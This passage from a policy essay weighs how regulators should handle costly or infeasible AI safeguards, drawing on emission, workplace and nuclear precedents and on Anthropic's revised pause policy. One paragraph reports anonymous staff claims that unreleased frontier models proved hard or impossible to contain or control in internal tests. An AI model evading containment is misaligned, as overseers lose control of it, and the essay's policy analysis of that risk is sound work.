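A regulator can also learn about costs from how developers respond to a fee. If a developer says a safeguard would cost $100 million a year, then installs it to avoid a $50 million fee, the true cost was probably below $50 million. But a fee achieves little if the firm paying it can't solve the problem, as when American oil refiners had to buy credits in place of biofuel that nobody was making. A fee is also a poor substitute for a safeguard against catastrophe, because paying it doesn't make a model safer.

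The regulator can instead require proof from whoever wants relief, as the D.C. Circuit did when carmakers asked for more time. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that bears it loses if nobody can prove anything. A developer can show what it tried, as General Motors did with its catalyst tests, but can't be expected to prove that no method will ever work. Small developers may need help with this, since they could have a valid objection but too few staff to document it.

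A rule can also set a date for comparing its forecast cost with what firms have spent. Reviews can correct mistakes in either direction. California kept its low-emission car standard through several reviews but dropped its early quotas for electric cars after experts examined the batteries.

Scheduled reviews should discourage exaggeration, because developers know that officials will later compare their forecasts with their accounts. But if officials tighten the rule when reported costs are low, developers have a reason to keep them high. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by collecting data that are hard to manipulate, such as computing overhead, refusal rates and release dates. It would need to start collecting them before the rule takes effect, since many studies of older rules failed for lack of a baseline.

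### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* they propose passing some rules now and delaying the duties until AI can do most of the compliance work. They call the condition that starts the duties an automatability trigger.

One example is a ban on exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that, compared with using the internet alone, raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or cut the cost of doing so by 50%. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this, which a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to.

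The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test existed that could tell which models it covered. The test would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model;
- be available to every affected company on fair terms;
- produce a summary that a person could easily check.

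This would cap one of the main costs of compliance, so the regulator wouldn't need to settle what manual testing costs. It would also create a market for the tool, since developers would know that a law would take effect once the tool existed. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main objection, that dangerous models may arrive before the tool does. The rule would then give the public no protection just when they needed it.

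The accuracy condition makes a long delay quite likely. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses, and nobody has that many. Even developers' own experts often can't say whether a given model is dangerous. Anthropic reports that it can't show the risk from its models is low, because they pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that passing these tests doesn't show the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

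Legislators could fix much of this by adding a latest start date, so that the duties began when the tool was ready or after 18 months, whichever came first. They could also relax the accuracy condition and let companies appeal to human experts. Some duties don't suit any such trigger. An AI agent can't guard the door of a data centre, for example, so a physical security rule that depended on automation would be delayed indefinitely.

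### If nobody can comply

Suppose a law requires the weights of any model that can automate AI research to be protected at RAND's highest security level, which is not yet achievable. American law offers at least three precedents for what should happen if a company trains such a model.

Workplace law requires OSHA to protect workers as far as is feasible for an industry, but no further. Because instruments could not yet check a stricter limit on the gas ethylene oxide, OSHA settled for a looser one than some health experts wanted. If AI law took this approach, officials would lower the requirement to the best security that a typical developer could achieve, and a company that met it could use its model. The public would bear the remaining risk, as hospital workers did with the gas.

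The law on outdoor air pollution requires EPA to set standards without considering cost. When EPA tightened its limit on ozone and added one for fine particles in 1997, industry groups argued that it should have considered cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had told EPA to set limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the justices found nothing that allowed it to weigh cost against health. States can still consider cost when they decide which polluters must cut their emissions, and by how much.

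The advantage of this approach is that the official standard still describes what is safe. But Los Angeles has missed federal ozone deadlines for decades, and people have gone on living and driving there. A similar AI law would keep the highest security level as the goal and require the company to have a plan for reaching it. A long delay in meeting the standard may be tolerable for pollution, which does its damage gradually and falls when emissions do. It is much harder to accept for model weights, because nobody can recall the copies once they are stolen.

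Nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence, and an applicant gets one only after showing that the public will be adequately protected. Under a similar rule, the company could not use its AI until it had achieved the required security, even if that took years.

Licensing can be very expensive. According to *Automated Compliance*, safety regulations account for a large share of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. By one estimate, special quality checks make up 23% of the cost of a plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its steel. Applicants can also fail for reasons outside their control. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished building it in the 1980s, but local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which never entered commercial service.

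The current federal proposals differ in how close they come to this model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and add that it would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act does set such standards. Its provision letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, long before most of its other measures.

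### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy resembled nuclear licensing because it included a promise to pause if required safeguards were missing. GovAI notes that the promise was weaker than it sounded, because from the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached the same level, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

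Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping the promise: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the future safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI, the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

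Some of these reasons are weaker arguments against a law than others. A law would also bind competitors, and passing one would mean that the political climate had changed. Companies would have much less incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold if government evaluators made the decision, as they could under the SAFE AI Act. The ambiguity of the tests is a stronger argument, because officials would have as much difficulty as Anthropic in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold.

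Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model but can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its main competitors can make such an argument but Anthropic can't yet match their safeguards. The company would also make a "significant effort" to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost were similar, though it might not delay a model to do so. The policy promises no delay in a close race with careless competitors, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

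### Relax the threshold, or hold it?

The best argument for relaxing a threshold is that careless developers may benefit if careful ones stop. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

Suppose a careful company leads the field, and its next model would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster because one safeguard is missing. If the company stops and a careless rival takes the lead with a model that has a 3% chance, the risk goes up. But stopping would also be believable evidence that the danger is real, because the company would be giving up its lead, and GovAI thinks a pause could have prompted collective action. If the government responded by making both companies wait for the safeguard, the risk might fall to 0.5%. Stopping would then be safer if the chance of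 that response were above 40%, since 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether stopping makes things worse depends on how others would react, which Anthropic can't know.

A law that covers both companies removes most of this difficulty, but if the careless rival is in another country, the government faces the same choice as the company did. In its policy, Anthropic therefore asks countries to harmonise their rules. This has some support inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply want to go as fast as possible, though it doesn't prove that other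 governments would cooperate.

Poor tests can also justify relaxing a threshold. If officials can't tell whether a model is dangerous, a strict rule may keep harmless, useful models off the market for years, including ones that could find security flaws before criminals do.

Officials set the threshold at the level of capability where they thought a model would be too dangerous without a certain safeguard. The case for holding it is that the model is no less dangerous if that safeguard turns out to be impossible. A developer that proves its claim has therefore given a good reason not to punish it for failing to build the safeguard, but not a reason to let it release the model.

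Some of the developers' own staff seem to reason this way. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

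The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the tests, so their claim doesn't prove that the safeguards are infeasible, but it is better evidence than a company's complaint about a proposed rule. Employees often own shares in their company and would lose money if it held back its best models, so they have little financial reason to exaggerate. Engineers who say a model can't be made safe enough to meet a rule usually want the company to hold it back, while a company that tells a regulator the same thing usually wants a weaker rule.

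Withholding a model from the public may not be enough to make it safe. Mills reports a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use, to which an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company could still use the model to write code or train its successor, and someone could still steal it. An approval requirement that applied only to release, as Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's, would leave those risks in place while the public lost the model's benefits. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use.

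Holding the threshold also preserves the incentive to find a way to meet it. Vinyl chloride producers found ways to meet their exposure limit after OSHA refused to relax it. If developers expect officials to relax the rules whenever a safeguard proves difficult, they have less reason to invest in one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a related argument in a September letter to the Senate, also signed by Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups. The groups want the government to set binding standards because they think companies have repeatedly shown that they can't be trusted to set their own.

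The two cases conflict less if officials ask what would still protect the public without the safeguard. If a broad filter or a limit on access covers the same danger, a waiver with an expiry date reduces public safety only slightly. If nothing else covers it, as with model weights that a hostile government could steal and use without any filter, officials should keep the threshold unless they have good evidence that a more dangerous rival would take the developer's place.

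In the 1973 case on car emissions, the judges thought that wrongly refusing the carmakers more time would do more harm than wrongly granting it. For an AI model that might help to cause a catastrophe, wrongly allowing a release is often the more harmful mistake. A model that officials wrongly hold back can be released later, though revenue and benefits are lost in the meantime, but nobody may be able to undo a release that goes badly wrong.

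Officials who keep a safety threshold in place should still give developers a way to meet it. Nuclear regulators can tell an applicant what to prove because engineers have studied for decades how reactors fail. AI regulators can't yet do this for every danger, and demanding proof that no existing test could provide would amount to a ban. They could avoid that by approving a model in stages, starting with a few vetted users and widening access as evidence accumulates, provided that the model's weights are secure enough for the first stage.
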